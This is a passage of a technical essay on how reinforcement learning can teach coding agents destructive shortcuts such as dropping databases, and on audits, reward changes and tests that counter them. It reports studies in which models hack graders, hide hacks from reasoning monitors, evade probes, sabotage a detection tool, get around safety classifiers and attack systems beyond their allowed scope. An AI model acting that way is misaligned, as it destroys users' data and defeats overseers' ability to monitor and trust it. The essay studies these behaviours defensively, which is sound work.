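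Attempts without a valid score need checking too. *LEGO-RL* excluded between 2.4% and 7.1% of attempts from training, depending on the harness, because they ended in time-outs or failed setups. This is sensible when the infrastructure is at fault. But an agent can also cause a time-out by deleting its own packages or stopping a service, and an audit of scored attempts alone would miss it.

**The monitor reads only the final diff.** The diff won't show that the agent dropped a database or deleted an untracked folder. A hard reset can even make the diff look better, because it removes a user's half-finished edits and leaves a smaller, tidier patch. Graders sometimes favour such patches. The grader in *MiMo-V2.6* ranks passing solutions partly by how small the change is, although it can also read the transcript and look for side effects. The copied code in CodeWorld could also look like ordinary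 new code in a diff, but the commands would show where it came from.

Reading only the commands can also miss a deletion that is visible in the diff. If an agent puts the deletion in the web shop's update script, the command log shows just an ordinary file edit.

**The harm a reset does depends on what it discards.** `git reset --hard` discards nothing if there are no uncommitted changes, but it can erase a day's work if there are. Many training containers start without uncommitted changes, so an auditor may find thousands of resets and correctly mark each one harmless, even though the agent may be learning to reset whenever it gets stuck.

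The auditor can also count how often the agent checked what it would destroy before deleting or resetting anything. For a Git reset, that means running `git status` or `git diff` and reading the result. For a database, it means checking which tables contain rows and where those rows came from. If 90% of resets at the first checkpoint follow such a check and only 30% do at the last, the agent has become less careful, even if it never lost anything in training.

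## Changing the reward so that destruction no longer pays

If an audit finds that dropping the web shop's database earns more reward than repairing it, the trainer can change the environment, the reward, or the choice of attempts to train on. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) groups the remedies into these three types and compares them in otherwise similar training runs. The agents in those runs tampered with tests and read leaked answers but did not destroy data, so the results apply only partly to destruction.

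### Closing the hole in the environment

The most direct remedy is to have the grader check that whatever should survive is still there. In the web shop, one extra test could look up ten of the old orders after the migration. Rebuilding would then pass 0% of the time instead of 90%, while repair would still pass 60%. Nobody would have to choose a penalty. Stricter isolation, such as fresh replay, doesn't add this check.

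The drawback is that somebody has to think of the check, task by task, before the agent finds the gap. Lu and colleagues automated this work. They used 256 Python repositories in eight groups, each with its own weakness, such as editable tests or answers left in the workspace. They fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on 8,000 honest and 3,000 hacking examples, then trained it for 160 updates of 256 rollouts each. During training, their method works as follows:

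1. The grader scores every rollout as usual, even one that looks like a hack.
2. A detector searches the passing rollouts for evidence in the code and its execution, such as edited tests or a different result in a clean copy. It ignores the model's reasoning and comments.
3. When the detector finds something, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, proposes a change to the environment, such as making the tests read-only.
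4. The trainer accepts the change only if the task description and existing tests are intact, the exploit now fails, and known good solutions still pass.
5. Later updates use the new version, and the trainer tries the same change on similar repositories.

Because the suspicious rollout keeps its reward, the agent gains nothing by hiding what it did. False alarms also do little harm, because a change that makes one valid solution fail should also make the known good ones fail, and the acceptance rules would then reject it. In two of the runs, 448 of the 29,709 valid solutions set off a repair attempt, and the rules rejected every resulting change.

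The table compares the remedies. The last column gives the share of 120 held-out tasks that the trained model genuinely solved at least once in eight tries. Before reinforcement learning, this share was 24.2%.

| Remedy | Rollouts that hacked during training | Held-out tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Penalty from a monitor that reads reasoning and code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Penalty from a monitor that reads code only | 0.25% | 39.2% |
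| Penalty based on the detector's evidence | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Dropping flagged tasks | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Masking flagged rollouts | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repairing the environment | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Repairing the environment did best, but it beat masking by only eight tasks in 120. The study spread 20 runs over about as many settings, so each row seems to come from a single run. Deng and colleagues found that runs with identical settings can differ quite a lot, so the order of the four best remedies is uncertain. The gap between them and the other three rows is much too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

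The timing of the fixes also matters. When Qwen3-32B tried to harden each environment before training, it fixed only nine of the 256, and the model hacked as much as it did with no remedy. Copying the early fixes to similar repositories secured 192. In another run, the repairs began only after the model was already hacking in 88.3% of training rollouts. The rate fell to zero within two updates, but the model still hacked 85.7% of the time on held-out tasks whose loopholes remained open. A trainer who closes a loophole late may get an agent that repairs databases in the corrected tasks but still drops them elsewhere.

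The closest parallel to the web shop is a set of 32 tasks with secure graders but only two or three tests each. Agents found formulas that gave the right answers only for the sample inputs. The trainer ran passing solutions on new inputs and, when their outputs differed, had Qwen3-32B write another test. Hacking fell from 22.3% to 2.1%. The equivalent in the web shop would be to notice that some passing rollouts end with 1,000 old orders and others with none.

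The acceptance rules protect honest work less well once the checks cover leftover state. Suppose an agent makes a good repair and clears a stale build folder along the way, and the detector flags the deletion. The repair model then proposes a check that the folder still exists. The trainer accepts this check because the flagged rollout fails it and the reference solution, which never touched the folder, passes. The agent now gets no reward for a good repair because of a harmless deletion. To prove their guarantee, Lu and colleagues assume that all valid solutions get the same test results, but valid repairs can leave different files behind. The trainer can reduce the problem by adding good solutions that delete things harmlessly to the known set.

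Lu and colleagues also studied only single-turn edits. They expect agents that work in persistent containers or with databases to need monitoring of the filesystem and system calls as well.

### Penalising flagged attempts

A trainer with thousands of tasks may not be able to write a check for each. They can instead run one monitor over all of the tasks and subtract a penalty from the reward of every rollout it flags.

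Let *g* be the extra reward that destruction earns, *d* the share of destructive rollouts that the monitor catches, and *c* the penalty. Destruction stops paying when the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

d × c > g, or c > g / d

In the migration task, rebuilding gains 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If the monitor catches half of the rebuilds, the penalty has to exceed 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If it catches only one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 3.

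Some developers set the reward for a confirmed hack to zero, as Xiaomi did for MiMo-V2.6. If the monitor catches a fraction d of rebuilds, the average reward for rebuilding is then 0.9 × (1 − d), which is less than the 0.6 for repair when d is more than a third.

Monitors also flag honest work. If *f* is the share of honest repairs that the monitor flags, repair loses f × c on average, and the condition becomes

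(d − f) × c > g

| Rebuilds caught | Repairs flagged by mistake | Penalty must exceed | Repair's average score at that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 20% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 40% | 3.00 | −0.60 |
| 10% | 0% | 3.00 | 0.60 |

In the fourth row, repairing and rebuilding both average −0.6, while an agent that submits nothing gets 0, so training would favour giving up. If the monitor flags repairs as often as rebuilds, no penalty works.

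Lower false-alarm rates also teach the agent to avoid useful deletions. Suppose that clearing a stale build folder first raises repair's pass rate from 60% to 70%. With a penalty of 0.6, this gain of 0.1 disappears once the monitor flags more than about 17% of such clean-ups (0.1 / 0.6), and the agent learns to work around stale files instead of removing them. A monitor that only searches for commands would far exceed that rate. In the earlier example of 400 rollouts, it flagged all 90 harmless deletions along with the 60 real losses. A trainer who wants to penalise destruction needs to compare the states before and after the command.

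The arithmetic treats *d* as fixed, but training can lower it by teaching the agent to fool the monitor. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model redefine the function that runs the tests. The monitor was either a larger language model acting as a judge or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They ran each setting ten times. With a simple penalty from either monitor, most runs still ended in hacking.

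The models had learned to make their hacks look innocent. The share of hacks with an explanation after the code was 5% without a monitor and 29% under the judge, and the share with labeled, printed test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Under the probe, the models first exploited mistakes it already made and later shifted their internal activations to avoid it.

For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made random mistakes, which leave no pattern to learn. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy. At 90% accuracy, hacking was no longer worthwhile because it earned less on average than an honest attempt. A hack earned 3.5 but lost 3 in nine cases out of ten, leaving an average of 0.8, while an honest attempt averaged about 1.25 even after false alarms.

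The penalty could be too small or too large. Penalties worth half the reward for a correct answer didn't stop the hacking. When the penalty was twice that reward and rose in proportion to the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated, with the model returning only wrong answers while it shifted its activations.

Penalties had looked much better in earlier experiments with the same model and loophole, which used three runs per setting. A penalty based on a probe prevented hacking in all three runs, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. With perfect labels, penalties kept hacking at about 0%, and discarding the hacks kept it at 0.9%. Penalties did worse in the later experiments, which is a reason not to choose a remedy based on three good runs.

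Wong and colleagues found that the model solved 19.4% of problems after training with a more capable judge, against 12.7% with a weaker one. Easier problems also helped. Without any monitor, every run on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest. The formula may explain this, since easier problems reduce the gain from cheating. Correcting tests that reject good repairs, for example, could raise repair's pass rate from 60% to 80%. Rebuilding would then gain only 0.1, and the required penalty would fall from 0.6 to 0.2.

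The evidence a monitor reads may matter more than the size of the penalty. When Lu and colleagues used a monitor that read the model's reasoning and code, it soon caught fewer than 1% of hacks. One model described loading leaked test data as "preheating" a cache. Penalties based on execution remained effective throughout training, but they gave a score of zero to more than ten valid solutions for every real hack, because some correct programs were too slow for the clean-copy test. For destruction, the natural equivalent of execution evidence is row counts and file listings, which would show the loss even if an agent described dropping a table as maintenance.

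**Penalising the reasoning.** Many models write out their reasoning before they act. *CoT Monitoring*, published by OpenAI researchers in March 2025, reported that a monitor that read a coding agent's reasoning caught reward hacking much better than one that saw only its actions and outputs. This makes it tempting to penalise the agent for what it writes in its reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), suggests that putting direct training pressure on a model's written reasoning backfires. Google examined a small training run, not part of any production model, that applied this pressure. Over the run, the model openly discussed shortcuts less and less, and its use of hacking-related terms fell by 61%. But signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it never mentioned rose from 11.2%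 to 36.4%.

If the 26% applies to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled while discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model discussed hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention its hacks less often, though it comes from only one pair of runs.

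In the web shop, an agent might write that it will drop the database because fixing the rows takes too long. A trainer who penalises that sentence may get an agent that still drops the database but doesn't write down its plan. So the trainer should leave the reasoning out of the score and have the auditor read it instead.

### Dropping the task or masking the attempt

A trainer can remove a task from the training pool once an agent exploits it, or exclude only the flagged rollouts, instead of applying a penalty. Both methods are simple, and neither directly rewards the agent for hiding exploits.

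Lu and colleagues removed a task from training as soon as their detector flagged any one of its 16 rollouts. By update 55, they had removed 251 of the 256 tasks. The model then trained on the remaining five and hacked more than it had with no remedy.

In the run without a remedy, hacking emerged 2.4 times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, because a shortcut raises the reward most where honest solutions are rare. Removing exploited tasks therefore takes away the ones the agent could have learned most from.

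False alarms empty the pool too, because each rollout is another chance for a mistake. If the detector wrongly flags a fraction α of valid solutions, and a task has *n* of them per visit, the chance of losing the task on that visit is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

A detector that wrongly flags 2% of honest attempts (α = 2%) would remove about 28% of easy tasks in a single pass, if each has 16 valid solutions.

Masking keeps the tasks, and in the same comparison it worked about as well as the better penalties. Its main drawback is again on hard tasks. If the only passing rollouts in a group are hacks and the trainer masks them, the remaining rollouts all have the same failing score, so the group provides no training signal. This happened in 18.2% of groups.

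Masking also depends more on detection than a penalty does. If the monitor catches half of the rebuilds, the other half still pass 90% of the time and beat repair. Training then keeps reinforcing rebuilding, only more slowly, and no masking setting can reverse that the way a large enough penalty would. Wong and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. When they discarded rollouts flagged by the probe, the model didn't shift its activations to avoid detection, but some runs still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Discarding rollouts flagged by the judge brought no benefit.

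A trainer can reasonably mask a few uncertain cases, or remove a task for a day while somebody repairs it. But permanently removing tasks to prevent destructive shortcuts would discard those with the messiest databases, which an agent most needs to practise on.

### Rewarding an agent for leaving things intact

OpenAI added a reward for preserving users' edits when it trained GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026. It had observed that Codex models were more likely to attempt data-destroying actions when they encountered a user's edits during a rollout. In reinforcement learning for the new model, a model simulating the user made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent earned a reward if it didn't revert them. OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex CLI telling the agent to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing. It built a separate test to measure the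 effect.

Suppose an agent is fixing a function that calculates shipping costs. Halfway through, the simulated user edits the same function to add a new country, and the tests start to fail. Restoring the file from the last commit would delete the user's edit. In an ordinary training container, the same command is a safe way to get back to working code, because every uncommitted change is usually the agent's own. To earn the reward here, the agent has to notice that someone else changed the file and fit its fix around that change.

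The simulated user thus makes the reward depend on *q*, the probability that what an agent destroys is valuable to somebody, and raises *q* above zero in some rollouts. Training also has to include files that nobody else has touched, where a reset is still fine, so that the agent learns to check and not just to avoid resets.

OpenAI's account doesn't specify the size of the reward, how the trainer recognised a reverted edit, or whether the agent also had to finish the task. The method covers edits to files, and the resulting care may not extend to databases. A trainer could build the same situation for the web shop by having a simulated customer place new orders while the agent works, since no setup script could regenerate them. The grader would check at the end whether those orders were still there.

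A bonus for leaving things intact should depend on doing the task, because an agent that does nothing leaves everything intact. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem with other small rewards in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to repair bugs in at most 15 turns. A patch that passed the tests earned 10, a failing patch 0, an empty patch −1, and an attempt without a submission −2. On each turn, the agent could also earn up to 0.4 for using the right format, making a valid tool call and choosing a suitable tool.

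An agent that issues 15 valid but useless commands and never submits can therefore get 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4, while one that submits a failing patch after eight turns gets at most 3.2. The model solved only 0.2% of the benchmark tasks, so the reward of 10 had little effect.

When Sun and colleagues added the rewards together, the share of attempts that ended in a submission fell from 47.6% to 1.4% over 100 updates, while the total reward kept rising. The model had learned to run the search command `grep` repeatedly until it ran out of turns.

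They then counted the small rewards only if the agent submitted a patch that changed something. The submission rate rose to 93.8% after 75 updates and fell to 80.6% after 100. This condition prevented the collapse, but the share of tasks solved stayed at 0.2%, so it didn't teach the model to repair anything.

The same choice arises with a bonus *b* for keeping the old orders. If the agent gets the bonus whether or not it passes, repair beats rebuilding when

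0.6 + b > 0.9, or b > 0.3

An idle agent also collects *b*, however. On a task where repairs almost never pass, it earns nearly as much as one that tries, and with a length penalty it earns more. If the bonus counts only for passing attempts, the condition is

0.6 × (1 + b) > 0.9, or b > 0.5

The gated bonus has to be larger, but an idle agent gets nothing.

If the grader can check for the orders, making their survival a condition of passing is simpler than adding a bonus, and rebuilding then earns 0. A bonus is more useful for precautions that aren't always necessary, such as exporting a database before dropping it. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the two extra steps reduce the expected reward by about 0.02, which a gated bonus of 0.05 would more than offset. The grader would have to restore the export and find the orders in it before awarding the bonus, because otherwise the agent could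 collect it for an empty file.

### Paying for an honest stop

Some tasks have no acceptable solution. Suppose the shop's owner wants to keep every order and forbids invented customer numbers, but the tests require a customer number on each order and nobody knows the missing ones. No repair that follows the owner's rules can pass, but rebuilding still passes 90% of the time. An agent that explains the conflict and stops gets a reward of 0.

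The reward for stopping has to exceed 0.9 to make stopping better than rebuilding on this task. But if the trainer gives the same reward for stopping on every task, anything above 0.6 makes stopping better than repairing a database that can be repaired, so a flat reward alone can't satisfy both conditions.

It can if the trainer also penalises destruction. With half of the rebuilds caught and a penalty *c*, rebuilding earns 0.9 − 0.5c, so the payment *s* has to satisfy

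0.9 − 0.5c < s < 0.6

With c = 1, any payment between 0.4 and 0.6 works. The range is empty unless *c* exceeds 0.6, the same threshold as before.

A trainer who builds some tasks to be impossible can give a reward of 1 for stopping on those and 0 for stopping on the rest. The agent then has to judge which kind it is facing. If it thinks the task is impossible with probability *b*, stopping earns *b* on average and attempting a repair earns 0.6 × (1 − *b*). Both earn 0.375 when *b* = 0.375. With a penalty of 1, rebuilding earns 0.4, so an agent this unsure still does best by dropping the database. The penalty must exceed 1.05 to ensure that rebuilding is never the best choice. Rebuilding is therefore more attractive when the agent is unsure whether a task is possible, and a trainer who sets the penalty using only clear cases will set it too low.

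Neither Wong and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues tested a reward for stopping, so the argument for it depends on this arithmetic. Sun and colleagues did the opposite by scoring an empty patch −1 and a wrong one 0, which favours submitting something over admitting failure.

Rewarding agents for reporting that a task can't be done also requires reliable labels. If a task's tests reject correct fixes, as Zhang and colleagues often found in SWE-Gym, but the trainer has marked the task as solvable, an agent that correctly reports the problem gets no reward. The grader also has to check what the report says, because an agent can easily claim that a task is impossible. For tasks built to be impossible, the grader can check whether the agent identifies the conflict that makes them so.

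With a simulated user, the agent could ask whether the old orders matter instead of ending the attempt. The user could reply that they are sample data or that the shop needs them. If they are sample data, the agent can drop the database and pass. If the shop needs them, the agent knows that it has to repair the data or report the conflict. Asking would use one step, and the trainer would have to vary the answers so that the agent can't guess them.

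## Testing whether the habit appears outside training

Fixing the reward changes what the agent learns next, but the agent may already have dropped thousands of databases in training. It will later work on machines where the data is real. Its behavior there depends on what it learned from those attempts, which trainers can't tell from its training scores.

### A habit or a pursuit of the check

The agent may have learned a fixed response of destroying and rebuilding whatever is broken (the habit hypothesis). Or it may have learned to work out which check decides success and do whatever passes it (the check-passing hypothesis), in which case dropping the database would be one of many ways to pass.

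Before the agent dropped a database in training, it had read both an error from that database and an instruction to make the tests pass, so it may have learned to respond to the error, the instruction, or both.

Both patterns occur elsewhere in machine learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. The paper also notes that a model could add a skip marker to every difficult test without reasoning about its score. It contrasts such habits with reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards.

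For the web shop, the two hypotheses make these predictions:

| Situation on a real machine | Habit | Check-passing |
|---|---|---|
| No grader: the owner only asks why the update script fails | Drops the database anyway | Has no reason to drop it |
| The owner's own tests have to pass | Drops it, even where a repair would be quicker | Drops it if that is the easiest way to pass, and otherwise may repair the data or skip a test |
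| The orders are plainly valuable, but no test covers them | Drops it | Drops it too, unless the agent expects somebody to check for the orders |

An auditor learns more by adding a test that looks up the old orders, because valuable data alone doesn't separate the hypotheses. With that test, an agent that aims only to pass the checks would keep the orders, while an agent with a fixed habit would still drop the database and fail. An agent that had learned to avoid losing data would keep the orders with or without the test.

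It is hard to remove the grader's influence, because an agent may suspect it is being scored even when it isn't. Both hypotheses can also be partly true of the same model.

### OpenAI's test of overwriting

OpenAI tests directly for destructive behavior by placing a user's changes and data in the working environment, where they get in the way of a task, and measuring whether the model can do the task without overwriting them. In OpenAI's earlier system cards, the score for avoiding destructive actions rose from about 0.75 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to about 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

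OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers three models: Sol, the largest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. It reports an avoidance score and a combined score, which also requires a correct result. The last column of the table below divides the combined score by the avoidance score.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided it and got the task right | Share correct among attempts that avoided it |
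|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 | 44% |

Sol overwrote something in 17% of attempts, up from 12% for GPT-5.5, an increase of about two-fifths. The combined score doesn't show this because Sol got more of its other attempts right, which offset the extra overwrites.

OpenAI also changed the prompting. It had tested and released earlier models with extra prompts urging them not to overwrite things, but it trained the GPT-5.6 models to manage without these prompts, partly to make them more autonomous. The card doesn't specify whether GPT-5.5 had its cautionary prompt when it scored 0.88 in this comparison. If it did, some of the gap comes from removing the prompt, and Sol may be no more inclined to overwrite things than GPT-5.5 was. For the same reason, the rise across the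 earlier cards mixes the effects of training and prompting.

The published scores also don't show whether overwriting helped. An auditor would need to know how often the attempts that overwrote something produced correct results. If Sol got 80% of those right, against 53% of the others, overwriting would look like a shortcut. If it got 30% right, the cause would more likely be carelessness or confusion.

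The test also can't distinguish a habit from behavior aimed at passing checks, because every attempt has a task to complete and the test never varies what the model expects someone to check. It closely resembles the training with simulated users who make conflicting edits, so a model can score well without being careful with databases.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports destructive actions in a different test, so its figures can't be compared directly with those above. The model works in realistic workplace applications, such as email, web browsing and project management. Every task has a safe solution, but the instructions are ambiguous and similar-looking items make it easy to act on the wrong one.

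Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases, Terra and Luna in 2.4%, and Astra in none. OpenAI then gave the models a confirmation policy, a written instruction on when to stop and get the user's approval. With the policy, the rate was 0.0% for all four models.

The behaviour is probably not a rigid habit if a paragraph of instructions can stop it, though a prompt can suppress a habit without removing it. The rates were also low to begin with, and the tasks weren't repairs of broken software. Sol's overall rate of bad outcomes, which also covers things like unauthorised purchases, fell only from 18.8% to 8.0% with the policy.

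An agent's written reasoning could help tell the hypotheses apart. If the agent mentions the tests before it drops a database, that points to check-passing. In a version of the overwriting test built to evaluate monitors, OpenAI found that Sol described its planned deletions and reversions more openly than GPT-5.5 did. That made these actions easier to detect from the reasoning alone, but it doesn't necessarily mean that Sol took them more often. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information, which is a step backwards for this kind of detection.

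### Simulating a model's everyday use

Purpose-built tests contain only the temptations their designers thought of, so OpenAI also simulates how a new model would handle tasks its own staff have already given to coding agents. For Sol, OpenAI took past sessions up to a certain point and had both Sol and GPT-5.5 continue from there. Another model made up the responses to their commands, which didn't run on the real systems. It based the responses on a copy of the codebase as it stood at the time, a store of earlier commands and their results, and the original session.

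To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed a judge model the original and the simulated session and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 42% of the time. Random guessing would give about 50%.

A monitor then rated each continuation from 0 to 4. Level 3 means misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include deleting data from cloud storage without asking, and turning off monitoring. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI hasn't observed any by Sol.

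Sol took level-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI saw increases of similar size in actual internal use. In one flagged case, Sol ran a destructive clean-up on three virtual machines the user hadn't named.

OpenAI attributes such behaviour mainly to the model being overeager and assuming that its instructions allow anything they don't explicitly forbid. It suspects that the increase in this behaviour with Sol comes partly from the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI's staff use a lot. System prompts that stress persistence can strengthen the effect.

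This explanation fits check-passing better than habit, because an overeager agent chooses its action to suit the obstacle. It differs slightly from check-passing, because an agent may pursue the user's goal too hard without thinking about a grader. In the web shop, such an agent would drop the database to get the software running, but it might stop if the owner mentioned that the orders mattered. A check-passing agent would stop only if it expected somebody to look for the orders. OpenAI's monitor doesn't distinguish between these motives.

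In September OpenAI repeated the exercise with 54,218 internal tasks and compared Astra with Sol. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063%), and Sol received 73 (0.135%). If the flags are independent, the difference is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Flags at levels 1 and 2 fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%.

Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol. This adjustment covers only awareness that the models wrote down.

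The flags also cover much more than destruction. OpenAI published four examples of Astra's level-3 behaviour, and none involves deleting data. They include using a service's password without permission and changing a safeguard that blocked a deployment. An auditor therefore can't conclude from the totals that Astra destroys data half as often as Sol.

### What agents do when the honest route is blocked

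Other tests in the GPT-6 card are more directly relevant to check-passing. In one, the model runs into a barrier, such as an access-denied error, while doing office work. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes.

In another test, OpenAI chose some of the hardest problems from a cybersecurity benchmark in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It planted a second copy of the text in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. Sol made a substantial attempt to get at the planted copy in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs.

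A tendency to pass the check by any available route would lead an agent to this shortcut, but a habit of destruction wouldn't, because the shortcut doesn't involve wiping or rebuilding. The 55.4% doesn't estimate how often Sol cheats in ordinary work, because the designers picked problems that were almost impossible to solve honestly and ran the test without the safeguards that users' versions have.

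The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Astra on simulated security exercises where the internet seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. This matches OpenAI's account of a model that treats anything not forbidden as allowed. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behavior.

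If destructive commands work the same way, a short instruction such as "the orders in this database are real, don't delete them" might prevent most losses. But owners can only give that instruction about data they know is at risk.

### Resuming a session just before the damage

For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic searched internal Claude Code sessions for cases in which that model or the older Claude Opus 4.6 had taken destructive actions without explicit permission, such as forceful Git operations, deleting files and stopping jobs. It cut each session off just before the destructive action, had both models generate the next action, and used a judge model to classify whether that action was destructive.

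Mythos Preview behaved less destructively than Opus 4.6, both in sessions from Opus 4.6 and in sessions from versions of Mythos Preview. The size of the gap depended heavily on which model the sessions came from. Anthropic gives the exact rates only in a chart and writes that all of them are below 50%. *Claude Code*, a page of third-party notes on the card, gives two conflicting readings of the chart. One has about 40% for Opus 4.6 and 15% for Mythos Preview, and the other has 40–48% and 18–25%. Mythos Preview's rate is clearly lower, but these figures are too uncertain to use as measurements.

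These rates can't be compared with rates in everyday use, because the researchers picked moments at which a model had already destroyed something. Suppose a model acts destructively 1% of the time at nine out of ten points in its sessions, and 40% of the time at the tenth. Its overall rate is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 4.9%

The risky points account for 0.04 / 0.049, or about 82%, of the destructive acts. If the researchers resume sessions at the places where destruction occurred, they should see it recur in about 0.82 × 0.40 + 0.18 × 0.01 ≈ 33% of cases. The rate in resumed sessions can therefore be 33% when the ordinary rate is about 5%, or much less if the risky points are rarer.

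The same selection also biases the comparison between models, because the Opus 4.6 sessions were chosen for that model's bad behavior, not Mythos Preview's. Mythos Preview also did better in its own sessions, which is stronger evidence. However, some of those sessions came from earlier versions of Mythos Preview, so not all the mistakes in them were made by the version tested.

Each model repeated the destructive act less than half the time when it returned to the same point. That doesn't fit a strict habit, which should recur nearly every time, but it could still fit a looser one that appears a third of the time. The researchers also sampled only one action, so an agent that listed the files before deleting them would have counted as harmless.

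Anthropic ran a second test in which another model simulated a live system. The agent was partway through a task that was hard to finish without side effects. It was short of time and couldn't reach a human. Mythos Preview acted destructively 0.3% of the time and gave up without properly searching for a safe solution a further 0.5% of the time.

Because both failures count, an agent can't score well by refusing every difficult task. The 0.3% is consistent with the much higher rates in the resumed sessions because it measures how often the model acts destructively in designed scenarios, whereas the resumed sessions begin at points where a model had already done so.

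Later system cards describe a similar pattern. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal activity suggests the model is aware these actions are out of bounds while it takes them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers and faulty permission checks, also in an attempt to finish the user's task.

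If the analysis of Mythos 5 is right, it counts against a simple version of the habit hypothesis, in which the agent wipes things because it never learned that doing so could matter. An agent that registers the action as transgressive and goes ahead anyway is putting the task first. Teaching agents to recognise destructive commands may then not be enough to stop agents from running them.

### Training models to cheat on purpose

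Released models differ in too many other ways for comparisons between them to show what reward hacking does. Anthropic has run two experiments in which it let a model learn to cheat and then tested it in other settings.

The first is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that they knew were exploitable, taken from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to its training tasks. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in about 12% of cases.

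Safety training on ordinary chat questions made the model behave well in chats, but not in tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer who tests such a model only in chats could miss the problem.

The researchers also tried telling the model during training that shortcuts were acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The actions and rewards were much the same with or without this prompt, so what a model learns from a shortcut depends partly on whether it is told the shortcut is permitted.

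This suggests that, for the web shop, the trainer could simply add a line to the task saying that the database is disposable and the agent may drop it, which is true in a training container. The agent might then learn to drop databases when it has permission, instead of learning that permission doesn't matter. Nobody has tested this on destructive commands, and the agent could still carry the habit to a machine where no such line appears. The trainer would at least need other tasks in which the data is valuable and the agent has no permission to delete it.

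In the second experiment, published in August 2026, Anthropic researchers trained an Opus-sized model, which they called Hacker-Opus, on 80 production environments they knew were exploitable. They meant this as a plausible stand-in for a training run without serious efforts to prevent cheating.

In simulated security tests, Hacker-Opus left its assigned area and attacked systems inside and outside the exercise to get an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked an outside system even after describing that system as real. The model never made unauthorised attacks in these tests before the training. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave dangerous advice when a grader rewarded that.

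The same model appeared aligned where there was no clear grader, or no way to gain reward by misbehaving. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task. Its written reasoning during the harmful acts focused strongly on satisfying the grader or getting a high score.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the no-grader row of the table, and its result fits the check-passing prediction. It also means standard alignment tests can miss the problem, because many of them contain nothing that looks like a grader. An auditor testing for destructive commands should run the agent both with and without a visible check, since good behaviour without one is weak evidence of how the agent will act when a user's test suite is failing.

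The two experiments gave different results on how far the harmful behaviour spreads beyond passing checks. In the earlier one, the model sabotaged a research tool although nothing rewarded it for doing so. Hacker-Opus showed no such behaviour. Neither experiment measured how often the model wiped folders or dropped databases on a user's machine.

### Changing what the model believes about its grader

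The most direct way to test for check-passing is to change what a model believes its grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Telling the model in the prompt isn't reliable, because the model may not believe it. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research published a method that alters the belief through further training.

They write large numbers of artificial documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treat an invented fact as true, and train the model on them. A single belief would prove little. If the documents say that graders like a certain style of code and the model starts to use it, the model may just have concluded that users like it too. So the method sets the grader against somebody else:

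1. Choose two mutually exclusive features, such as two ways of writing a loop in Python.
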